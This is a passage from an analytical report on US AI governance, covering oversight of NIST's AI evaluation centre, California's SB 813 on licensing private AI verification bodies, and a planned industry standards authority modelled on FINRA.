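- Congress sets the agency's budget and legal duties. Its committees can hold hearings, demand documents and send letters.
- The White House and the Commerce Department choose NIST's leaders, set priorities and move staff. They can get almost any internal document by asking for it.
- The department's inspector general and the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, can audit NIST. They can see internal files but can only recommend changes.
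- The public can comment when NIST asks for views. In early 2026, for example, ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* gave deadlines of 9 March for comments on the security of AI agents and 2 April for comments on their identity and authorisation.
- Anyone can request records under the Freedom of Information Act and sue if NIST refuses. However, the law on research agreements protects members' trade secrets, and lets NIST withhold some joint results for up to five years.

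Courts have a smaller role than they do in Europe, because American judges generally review an agency's decision only if it has legal consequences, and voluntary guidance usually has none. NIST also doesn't have to give reasoned answers to comments, as it would if it were making a binding rule. Congress and the president therefore hold most of the power.

### Congress asks about research money

Congress used its power before the institute had properly started. On 14 December 2023, six members of the House Science Committee, three from each party, wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, about the institute's plans to fund outside research. They included the committee's Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research*, 2023).

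Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* (2023) reports that House lawmakers wanted to know how NIST would award and oversee the grant money. They also complained that AI safety researchers often relied on one another's findings without enough criticism from outside experts. This was a fair worry, because in a young field the people best qualified to judge a proposal may also be hoping for a grant.

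NIST had good reason to take the questions seriously, because the legislators asking them could help decide whether the institute had any money to spend, a power the European Ombudsman lacked. Ten weeks later, three of the letter's six signatories joined other members in asking the House Appropriations Committee for an extra $10 million for the institute, according to the Office of Rep. Haley Stevens' *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024). NIST therefore had to consider the opinion of legislators who supported its mission but still wanted evidence of good management. It is unclear whether it changed its grant plans because of the letter.

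### New terms for the consortium

The executive branch made a much larger change in 2025. Trump repealed Biden's order on AI when he returned to office in January, as the Republican platform he campaigned on had promised. A new order called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

In early March, NIST sent consortium members an updated research agreement. Genevieve Smith (2025), citing *Wired*, wrote that the new agreement removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills expected of members and gave priority to reducing ideological bias. The earlier agreement had encouraged researchers to identify discrimination in a model's output. Biometric Update's *As Trump’s AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked* goes further, saying that NIST told scientists to remove all references to the three terms from their objectives.

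Both accounts are secondhand, but NIST's own documents confirm the general direction. The 2023 founding notice listed AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness among the areas of expertise NIST wanted. When NIST relaunched the consortium in May 2026, it emphasised innovation, adoption and the promotion of American AI. But the agency kept some of the earlier work. One task group is developing tools to assess AI's risks and impacts, and another deals with misinformation and leaks of sensitive information. NIST also restarted the group on chemical and biological security.

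Suppose a team had spent 2024 developing a test for whether hiring software gives disabled applicants unfairly low scores. Under the new terms, NIST would no longer list fairness among the skills it wanted, and the team might lose its place in the programme even though nobody had found a fault in the test. If the members refused to sign the amendment, they would have to leave the consortium.

This also counts as accountability under Grant and Keohane's delegation model. Voters elected a president whose party had promised a different AI policy, and a government agency carried it out. If NIST had kept its old priorities, it would have defied the people entitled to direct it. Those who lose by the change, such as the disabled applicants, have to wait for another election or persuade Congress to intervene.

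An elected government has a good claim to choose which questions NIST studies, including whether fairness or cybersecurity gets more money. But if it could also change or suppress unwelcome test results, nobody would have much reason to trust NIST's measurements.

### Closer to the White House

That difference became more pressing in 2026. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research on how safely AI systems perform. Congress began asking why in August, but publication had not resumed by November.

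The centre had also lost two directors. The government hired the first in April and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as the centre's acting director.

Meanwhile, the White House was taking a larger part in running the centre. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, describes a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to co-manage the centre. Two former officials told AP that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

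The centre's latest name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), also came from President Trump, who ordered agencies to call AI "super intelligence". Dinner (2026), in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*, describes how NASA's leaders pressed staff to make the same change quickly. NIST had retitled its main AI page by the end of September. Renaming a web page doesn't harm safety tests, but it shows how directly the White House can instruct a technical agency.

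Critics told AP that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought a closer connection to the president could bring it more attention and money. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a result, but since the centre no longer publishes its reports, outsiders would have little chance of finding out if someone had.

An informal reporting line also makes it harder to tell who is responsible. If a congressional committee asked why the centre had withheld a report, NIST's director could attribute the decision to the White House, whose advisers often resist testifying. This is Bovens's problem of many hands, and it weakens oversight by Congress, the forum best placed to question the president's staff.

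### Money and access to models

The centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. If each technical employee costs $250,000 a year, including benefits and overheads, the entire budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. AI companies can easily outbid the government for specialists, so the centre's director may struggle to keep enough staff who can tell when a developer's explanation is wrong.

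Even so, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to Edwards (2026) in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had just signed agreements that let it test their models before and after release. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, which helps evaluators find out what a model could do if a criminal got around its protections.

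This access is valuable, but it comes through voluntary agreements with the companies. The centre has no enforcement powers like those of the EU's AI Office. If a company refused to supply a model without its safeguards, the centre could publicise the refusal but would risk losing that company's cooperation on the next model.

The centre is also industry's main contact in government for testing commercial AI, which adds to the problem. Officials who need developers to remain willing to share their models have a reason to soften their test findings. This incentive does not prove capture. A bad report could also embarrass a developer, and companies may value the centre because customers trust a government evaluator more than they trust the companies.

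Industry has often supported the centre. Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* found that groups representing Meta, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI were pressing Congress to fund the original institute and make it permanent. In 2026, OpenAI asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, although it now also plans, with Google and Anthropic, a standards authority outside government. A larger public budget would make the centre less dependent on borrowed expertise but would not give it the right to demand a model from a developer.

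### Would a permanent law help?

Four senators from both parties introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act in February 2026. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* explains that the bill would write the centre into law and direct NIST to develop tools for testing AI and protecting it from misuse. An earlier version passed a Senate committee in 2024 but went no further. In the House, Jay Obernolte, one of the signatories of the 2023 letter, has said he will introduce his own bill.

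A law would make the centre harder to abolish or redirect, because a president would need Congress to change the centre's duties. A president could still choose a weak director or ask for a small budget. The Senate bill would require audits of temporary fellows, but the Government Accountability Office review it orders would cover federal regulations that may hold back AI innovation, not the centre's conduct.

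Congress could require the centre to publish each evaluation within a fixed time, with exceptions for trade secrets and dangerous technical details. The president could still decide what the centre should study, but officials would need a legal reason to withhold a finding.

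## California's proposal to license private AI safety bodies

NIST's centre has few staff to test models and can test one only if the developer agrees. A state could rely less on its own experts by licensing private organisations to check developers. California considered this in Senate Bill 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney rewrote in March 2025 to deal with AI. Under that version, state-approved private bodies would have certified AI models, and a certificate would have protected the developer from most lawsuits. Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much weaker version in September 2026.

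### Regulatory markets

The bill resembles a proposal that Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic first published in 2019. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) argues that legislators struggle to turn a goal such as non-discrimination into technical requirements. It also argues that if legislators leave the task to industry standards bodies, private actors end up making choices about values that accountable governments should make.

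Hadfield and Clark would divide the work as follows:

1. The government sets the outcome it wants. This can be a number, such as the share of fraudulent transactions that a bank's software approves, or a principle, such as a ban on hiring practices that unjustifiably disadvantage a protected group.
2. Private regulators apply for a licence by showing that their methods achieve the outcome.
3. Companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but they can choose which one.
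4. The government audits the regulators and can take away the licence of one that misses the outcome.

The regulators compete for clients, so they have a reason to find cheaper and better ways of checking. For example, a bank regulator might build software that continually samples banks' transactions. Hadfield and Clark think that such tools are essential and that governments are unlikely to build them. They don't expect regulatory markets to suit every problem.

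The approach depends on the government noticing when a regulator fails. That is feasible for fraud, which is common enough to count. It is much harder for rare disasters, because a regulator whose clients have never caused one may just have been lucky.

### What the 2025 bill proposed

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 813* (2025) would have had the state's Attorney General designate at least one private "multistakeholder regulatory organization", or MRO, for a renewable term of three years. The bill differed from a regulatory market in that developers did not have to seek certification and the state did not set precise outcomes. The Attorney General had to decide whether an applicant's plan ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk", which the bill did not define.

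Among other things, the plan had to explain how the MRO would:

- audit developers before and after they released a model, and decide which changes to a model required a new certificate;
- address severe risks, including cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, malign persuasion and models that act autonomously;
- make developers disclose risks and incidents, and protect whistleblowers;
- respond if a developer stopped complying after certification;
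- collect data for public reports while protecting trade secrets.

The bill also required the Attorney General to consider the applicant's staff, the rigour of its methods and its independence from the AI industry, but it set no limit on industry money or on board seats for people from AI companies. Each year the MRO would audit its own board, resources, funding and civil society representation, and send the Attorney General the results. Sen. McNerney's office described the bodies as nonprofit panels, though the bill did not require them to be nonprofit. It also set no minimum for civil society members, despite calling the bodies "multistakeholder".

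Each MRO would also have to report annually to the Attorney General and the Legislature on the risks it had observed, the combined results of its assessments, and whether developers had made the changes it prescribed.

The Attorney General could revoke a designation if the MRO's plan was materially misleading, or if the MRO systematically failed to follow the plan, lost its independence, or used methods that new technology had made obsolete. The Attorney General could also revoke it if a certified model caused a significant harm. This last ground was the closest to Hadfield and Clark's idea, because it depended on the MRO's results.

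However, the Attorney General could not modify a plan, only accept or refuse it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, also pointed out that the bill made no specific provision for monitoring an MRO beyond reading the reports it sent in.

### Where the clients would go

The committee's analysis warned of a race to the bottom, in which MROs lower their standards to attract developers. Whether that happens depends partly on how often the state inspects.

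Suppose a law requires certification, and ten developers are split evenly between two licensed bodies, one strict and one lenient. All figures here are illustrative. Both bodies charge $1 million a year, but the strict one also requires tests that cost each developer $3 million. The lenient body does not achieve the outcome the state requires. If the state inspects it, it loses its licence, and each of its clients loses $10 million in sales while getting a new certificate.

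| How often the state inspects | Yearly cost of using the strict body | Expected yearly cost of using the lenient body |
|---|---|---|
| Once in ten years | $4 million | $1 million + 10% of $10 million = $2 million |
| Once in two years | $4 million | $1 million + 50% of $10 million = $6 million |

If inspections are rare, the strict body's five clients can each save $2 million a year by leaving. If they all leave, the strict body loses its $5 million income and has to relax its tests or close. If inspections are frequent, the lenient body loses its clients instead. The costs are equal when the chance of an inspection is 30 per cent a year.

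California's bill would have made inspections less effective because a developer that lost its certificate could have kept selling its model. If losing the certificate cost a developer only $4 million, the lenient body would cost $3 million a year even with an inspection every two years, and developers would still choose it.

The bill's supporters hoped for the opposite result. The bill's text predicted "a race to the top", in which developers would want a certificate because customers trusted it. In the example, the strict body would keep its clients despite rare inspections if its better reputation were worth more than $2 million a year to each of them. But customers would need to know which body was stricter, and the bill required only combined results in the annual reports.

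How the regulators are rewarded also matters. *Both eyes open* (2023), a study based on evolutionary game theory, found that incentives can harm a regulatory market if they make regulators and companies adversaries. Incentives that reward deterrence worked much better in its model. This makes sense because a regulator paid only for catching violations would earn nothing if it prevented them all.

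### Protection from lawsuits

The bill's main incentive for developers was an affirmative defence in lawsuits over injuries and property damage. A defendant could escape liability by showing that an MRO had certified the AI model or application at the time of the injury, unless the claim was for intentional misconduct.

The Senate Judiciary Committee analysis called this near total immunity and gave the example of a company that puts certified self-driving software in its cars. The company notices serious safety problems but sends the cars out, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The family could hold neither the company nor the developer liable. The Attorney General could revoke the MRO's designation, but the family would receive no compensation.

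The defence would also have given companies a reason not to investigate a certified product, since knowing about a danger might make a later injury look intentional. In the case against ASME, Justice Blackmun had worried about a similar incentive to remain ignorant.

The bill's supporters argued that a lower risk of lawsuits would encourage investment and reward good practice. A group of academics and civil society experts wrote that independent experts could set strong standards while answering to government leaders. Unlike a court, a certifier can also stop a dangerous product before anyone is hurt. But injured people could not start a case before the Attorney General as they could in court, and developers would have chosen their own certifiers.

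The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent plaintiffs, replied that courts can already consider whether a defendant followed a meaningful safety standard. If so, the defence would have made the most difference in cases where an MRO's standard was poor, and victims in those cases most need to be able to go to court.

McNerney agreed to soften the protection in April 2025. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the amended bill, under which courts would presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, but a plaintiff could rebut this with evidence. Companies that only used the model no longer had any special protection. The Attorney General would also have to write conflict-of-interest rules requiring MROs to report on their directors, donors and income from certification. By January 2026, the Office of Senate Floor Analyses'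 *SB 813* (2026) no longer listed the presumption among the bill's provisions.

### Could the state supervise the bodies?

The California Chamber of Commerce objected that the Attorney General's office lacked the technical expertise to approve MROs. In the example of the two bodies, inspectors without that expertise might recognise the lenient body's failure only half the time. An inspection every two years would then lead to revocation once in four years on average. The lenient body would cost a developer $3.5 million a year, and clients would return to it.

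Supporters could answer that the bill used private experts because governments cannot keep up with AI. This is a good reason to let private experts test models, but the state still needs people who can judge whether those experts test them well. It may need fewer people than it would to test every model itself, since checking a sample of certificates takes less work.

A small market would also make revocation harder. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, told the committee that probably only a handful of bodies, itself included, had the necessary expertise. If most developers relied on a single MRO, the Attorney General might hesitate to revoke its licence because its clients would have no alternative. Fathom hoped to get a licence and so had an interest in the terms, though that does not make its arguments wrong.

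Industry groups opposed the bill for different reasons. TechNet, which represents technology companies, feared that the MROs would leave out industry's views and wanted California to build on the work of ISO and ANSI instead.

### The law that passed

The January 2026 version replaced MROs with "independent verification organizations", or IVOs, and had a new state commission designate them. The Senate passed it 31 to 7. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes a later version, in which a seven-member commission would write minimum standards and more demanding ones for private auditors to apply. This version was closer to a regulatory market, since a public body would decide what counted as safe enough. The Chamber of Commerce replied that no seven people could have the expertise to judge standards for every industry.

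Legislators dropped the commission before the final vote. The bill Newsom signed on 9 September, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the commission's work to the state's Government Operations Agency. The agency must publish criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending or ending a designation. An IVO may charge the companies it assesses a market rate, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The agency must also consider whether an IVO is free from those companies' control.

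The law is weaker than the 2025 bill in several respects. Harm caused by an approved model is no longer a separate ground for revocation, although the agency could treat it as a sign of incompetence. An IVO's annual report has to cover its methods and any changes in its governance or funding, but not the results of its assessments, so legislators might not learn from it whether any models failed.

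Developers still do not have to hire an IVO, and they have less reason to now that the legal protection is gone. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case, so the developer can tell the jury about the audit and the plaintiff can dispute its quality.

Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. From 2029, anyone who audits AI systems' internal controls for compliance with California law must register with the state, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Auditors may not assess their own earlier work or assign anyone who, within the past year, was responsible at the client company for the subject of the audit.

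### Plans for a stronger system

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom moved the deadline for the IVO criteria from January 2028 to May 2027. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) also asked for advice on placing IVOs inside the largest developers' laboratories.

The state published the resulting report in November, and its proposals would bring California much closer to a regulatory market. Hadfield was one of the report's four outside advisers. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) says that the state would set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's development. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that California would license the IVOs and could revoke their licences. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous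 AI models* adds that the IVOs would have to give state regulators their unredacted findings.

The report also suggests that officials might assign evaluators to developers. A staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers. The ban on payment by results does not remove that pressure, because a developer can still hire somebody else next year. If the state assigned the work, evaluators would not lose clients for being strict. But this would also remove the competition that Hadfield and Clark expect to produce better methods, unless the state gave more work to the evaluators that did it well.

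None of this is binding without new legislation, and California's legislators return on 7 December 2026. Other states have taken up parts of the idea. Illinois's legislature passed a bill in 2026 that requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. TechNet cited an IVO proposal in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut as signs of a growing patchwork of state rules.

In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft in June 2026 that would have a federal AI centre license IVOs. The centre could suspend or revoke a licence, and large developers would have to hire an IVO twice a year.

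### Anthropic's draft without licences

Anthropic circulated a different federal bill in Congress, which Politico revealed in October 2026. Its evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a licence. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* explains that developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Evaluators that found an imminent risk covered by the bill would have to tell the department within 72 hours, and the department could then ask a federal judge to halt the model.

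A dangerous model could therefore have serious consequences for its developer, but an evaluator that repeatedly missed such dangers would have no licence that could be revoked. In June, Anthropic's own policy framework had suggested exploring a licensing system, along with public or pooled funding to keep evaluators financially independent of developers.

According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the draft would also override some state laws on outside evaluation. This could affect California's plans. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, responded to criticism by promising to clarify that states would keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators. In the blog post *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi quotes this statement and finds it inadequate.

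There is still a case for requiring only registration, because an administration that can revoke licences could use that power against an evaluator whose findings it dislikes. The White House has been taking closer control of NIST's centre. If Congress left licensing to the states, a president could not use it to silence an evaluator, though a governor might.

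## The standards authority planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body for the most advanced AI models. They are modeling it on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which makes and enforces rules for American securities brokers. Brokers have to obey FINRA because federal law requires them to join, and a federal regulator oversees FINRA. At least at first, no law would require AI companies to join the planned body, and no government would supervise it.

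### What Hassabis proposed

The idea comes from an essay of 14 July 2026 by Demis Hassabis, who was then chief executive of Google DeepMind. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, called for a self-regulatory organisation or public-private partnership under federal oversight. It would work in four steps:

1. The body chooses benchmarks that decide which models count as "frontier" models.
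2. Developers of those models voluntarily share each new one up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests the model for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs of deception. Federal agencies and national laboratories help with tests that concern national security.
4. Once the tests have proved reliable, a frontier model has to pass them before anyone can deploy it in the United States.

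Models below the threshold would be exempt, which would spare most start-ups and universities. The body would update its tests, perhaps every quarter. It would consult the developers when writing them at first, and later prepare secret tests of its own so that nobody could train a model to pass them. If the risks became serious enough, it could coordinate a slowdown.

Hassabis expected most of the money to come from industry, because specialists and computing are expensive. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The essay does not say how many seats the large companies would hold, and it reserves none for consumers, workers or anyone else the models affect.

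The proposal quickly gained support. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among its supporters. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who usually opposes regulation of technology, preferred it to direct government regulation. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic favoured a stronger body, a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power from its first day to block a model's release.

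### What is confirmed and what is reported

The companies have confirmed very little. On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body based on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Hassabis had mentioned the proposal again on social media three days earlier, while supporting Amodei's call for slower development.

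Most other details come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information, a technology news outlet. Its article *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the talks had begun before Amodei's call. Another, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, added on 24 September that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. The companies have tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

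李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, published by the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, summarizes that article in detail. The authority would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and certify independent auditors. It would also spell out how companies should carry out their existing voluntary safety promises.

The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. The Commerce Department's AI centre already does some of this work, but members of the group doubted that it had the resources to test increasingly complex models. The group had not settled the authority's membership either. It did not expect Meta or many open-source developers to be in the first round of assessments, though they might be included later if their models crossed the threshold.

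The people discussed for senior posts included Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI, Arati Prabhakar, who ran President Biden's science office, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) says the companies had approached Krishnan and Prabhakar, but 李 notes that the companies had not formally contacted some of those discussed.

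Paul Christiano, a possible scientific adviser, sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and would have to give up that seat to be independent in the usual sense. Christiano also advises the Commerce Department's AI centre.

The authority's enforcement powers remain unknown (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026), as do its budget and the division of board seats. As of early December, none of the three companies appears to have announced a charter, a chief executive or a launch date. Hassabis told Axios in July that he wanted the body to start work before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). According to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), he stepped down as head of Google's AI work in August, is now Google DeepMind's chair and intends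 to spend more time on policy.

### The stalled White House order

The companies first asked for a body under federal oversight. In July Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering one, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped design. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises FINRA, would have overseen it. This was a strange choice for AI, and the president probably could not have put it fully into effect alone. The law that lets the SEC supervise FINRA covers associations of brokers and dealers, so Congress would very likely have had to extend it before an AI body could have similar powers.

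Stan writes that a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration, and 李 writes that it stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

On 29 September, five days after The Information described the authority, President Trump signed a separate, voluntary White House accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, and with OpenAI's president. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that each company promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to review the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said about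 ten people would oversee it.

The signatories met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, they agreed that each company would hire its external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. Each "will aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the same January date. These reports mention no penalty for missing a date.

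The accord affects one of the planned authority's main tasks, certifying auditors, though it doesn't create the authority itself. The companies will probably choose their auditors before the authority exists. If the authority later wanted to reject one of those auditors, it would have to overrule a founding member's choice.

### How FINRA gets its power

FINRA's legal basis dates from 1938, when Congress allowed brokers' associations to register with the SEC and regulate their own members. William O. Douglas, then chair of the SEC, compared the government's role to keeping a loaded shotgun behind the door and hoping never to use it. FINRA was formed in 2007 and oversees more than 3,000 firms. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains that FINRA is a private non-profit organisation funded by its members' fees.

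Membership was voluntary at first, but brokers had a strong reason to join because the law let the association stop its members from giving trade discounts to outsiders. In 1983 Congress made membership compulsory for nearly all firms that trade securities with the public. That change took 45 years, but Hassabis thinks a similar change could happen quickly for AI.

FINRA must file a proposed rule with the SEC, which publishes it for comment and can reject it if it does not serve the aims of the securities laws, including protecting investors. Some rules, such as those on fees, can take effect at once, but the SEC can suspend them. The SEC can also add to or delete from FINRA's rules on its own initiative.

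The SEC also reviews FINRA's disciplinary decisions. If FINRA seeks to fine a brokerage for misleading customers, a panel of one FINRA hearing officer and, usually, two people with industry experience hears the case. The brokerage can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal appeals court. The SEC can cancel or reduce the fine but cannot raise it, so this process protects brokers from harsh decisions more than it protects customers from lenient ones. Customers can claim compensation from a broker through arbitration, but they cannot appeal if FINRA drops a case.

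FINRA is also accountable to the SEC, which inspects it and can censure it, limit its activities, remove its directors for serious failures or revoke its registration. Every three years the Government Accountability Office examines how well the SEC oversees FINRA.

FINRA's board must also have more public governors, who have no significant business ties to the industry, than industry governors. This hasn't ended worries about capture. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy describe a concern about "composition drift", in which public governors develop conflicts of interest and the board gradually loses sight of the public's priorities.

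FINRA's penalties range from fines to expulsion. In 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, its largest fine up to then, and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million in compensation. The fine was about 6 per cent of Robinhood's previous-year revenue of about $959 million. Expulsion is far worse, because a firm that has to be a member cannot legally trade with the public after it is expelled.

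Critics think FINRA is too lenient even with these powers. Kahn says Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the firms that fund it. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that some large brokerages find occasional fines cheaper than proper compliance. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", it did not apply the label to any. The consultancy SLCG identified at least 13 that deserved the label, though SLCG advises law firms that litigate over securities and so has an interest in finding bad brokers.

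### The challenge to FINRA's power to expel

Some brokers argue that FINRA has too much power for a private body. Under the US constitution, a private organisation can help a federal agency apply the law only if the agency keeps control. In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington held on this basis that FINRA probably could not use a fast procedure to expel Alpine Securities, a brokerage, before the SEC could review the decision. Expulsion could have destroyed the firm before anyone heard its appeal. The court let the rest of FINRA's case against Alpine continue, and the Supreme Court declined to take up the dispute in 2025.

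That year the Supreme Court also upheld a federal telecommunications fund that a private company helps to run. The company only gives advice and does calculations, and the federal agency makes the decisions. An act of Congress requiring AI models to pass the authority's tests would therefore be safest if a public agency could review any ban on a model before the ban took effect.

A voluntary authority would avoid this constitutional problem because it would not exercise government power, but for the same reason it could not keep a model off the market.

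### Which consequences disappear

The differences are clearest in what happens when something goes wrong. The right-hand column applies if the three companies go ahead without a law or a public supervisor.

| Event | FINRA | The planned authority |
|---|---|---|
| A company refuses to join | It generally cannot trade securities with the public | It can go on releasing models |
| A member breaks a rule | FINRA can fine, suspend or expel it | The authority can do only what the member has agreed to |
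| The body writes a weak rule | The SEC can reject or change the rule | Only the authority's own board or members can change it |
| The body punishes a member unfairly | The SEC and then a court can review the penalty | The member can resign or sue under ordinary law |
| The body ignores violations | The SEC can censure it or revoke its registration | Outsiders can criticise it |

Suppose the authority requires members to delay any model that gives too much help with biological weapons, and one member's model fails the test. Fixing it would take 30 days, and the company expects the model to earn $10 million a day, so a delay would cost $300 million. If the members have capped fines at $50 million, the company saves $250 million by releasing the model and paying the fine. If it can resign before the fine takes effect, it saves all $300 million.

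If a law barred non-members from selling frontier models in the United States, resignation or expulsion would cost the company $10 million a day for as long as it stayed out. After a month, breaking the rule would cost more than repairing the model. Only the law differs between the two cases, which have the same test, staff and standard.

Publicity could partly substitute for legal enforcement. If a developer left the authority after failing a safety test, a bank might cancel its contract with the developer, and an insurer might raise the developer's premiums. But they would have to know about the failure, and the reported plan does not require the authority to publish it.

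The founders would lose out too, because the authority could not count on the legal protection that FINRA has. American courts generally protect FINRA from lawsuits for damages over its regulatory work, largely because it performs a public function under the SEC's supervision. Antitrust law would also apply to the authority, as it did to the engineers' society that wrote the boiler code. These legal risks may be one reason the companies wanted federal oversight.

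### Two earlier industry bodies

AI companies have founded joint organisations before. Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI in 2016, and Apple joined soon afterwards. It invited charities and universities to join and gave people from outside the companies half the seats on its first full board. On paper this was more balanced than the arrangement in Hassabis's essay. However, the Partnership produces research and recommended practices, and it cannot make its members follow them.

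Access Now, an international digital rights group, resigned from the Partnership in October 2020. It wrote in its letter that it had not found the Partnership to have changed member companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically. It also saw civil society's role in the organisation shrinking. Access Now had come to favour an outright ban on facial recognition and similar technologies that allow mass surveillance, and a partnership that included their developers was unlikely to support such a ban.

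This was one member's judgement. Other charities stayed, and some may have found the meetings useful for learning what companies were planning. But Access Now's complaint is important because the Partnership had the balanced board that reformers often ask for. Seats on it gave outsiders a say over the organisation's publications, but not over what Facebook or Google did.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI took a narrower approach when they founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. Only companies that develop advanced models can be full members. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Representatives of the member companies run the Forum, which funds safety research, publishes advice on testing and helps its members share information about threats and weaknesses in their models. Its founders also promised a board of people with varied backgrounds, who would advise the Forum but not control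 its decisions.

Companies are more willing to describe a dangerous weakness to a few rivals with the same problem than to a large meeting, which is an advantage of the Forum's narrow membership. But the Forum is accountable to the companies whose conduct it discusses. According to 李's summary, someone who had worked with the Forum told The Information that new organisations don't necessarily solve AI governance problems, and that companies and policymakers sometimes create them to respond to public worries.

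The planned authority would go further than the Partnership or the Forum if it could certify auditors or assess particular models. It would then make decisions that a company might dislike, which neither organisation was set up to do.

### What does leaving achieve?

Mueller, the critic of ICANN, counted leaving among the ways to keep an organisation in check. It works when the organisation needs what the departing member provides. When Access Now left, the Partnership lost Access Now's expertise and some of its own credibility. But Access Now neither funded the Partnership nor owned any of the technology under discussion, so the companies could continue as before, and the Partnership survived.

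The resignation still achieved something. Access Now published its reasons, which gave journalists and legislators evidence about the Partnership that they could not easily have got from outside. It also stopped lending its name to an organisation it no longer believed in. But a resignation works as a sanction mainly once. A charity that has left can no longer read the drafts or object in meetings, so the companies may face less opposition.

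If the three founders shared the authority's costs equally, any one of them could withdraw a third of the budget and all access to its own models. The authority's staff would know this whenever they tested a founder's model. Companies had the same advantage during the drafting of the European code of practice, when Google and Meta could threaten not to sign.

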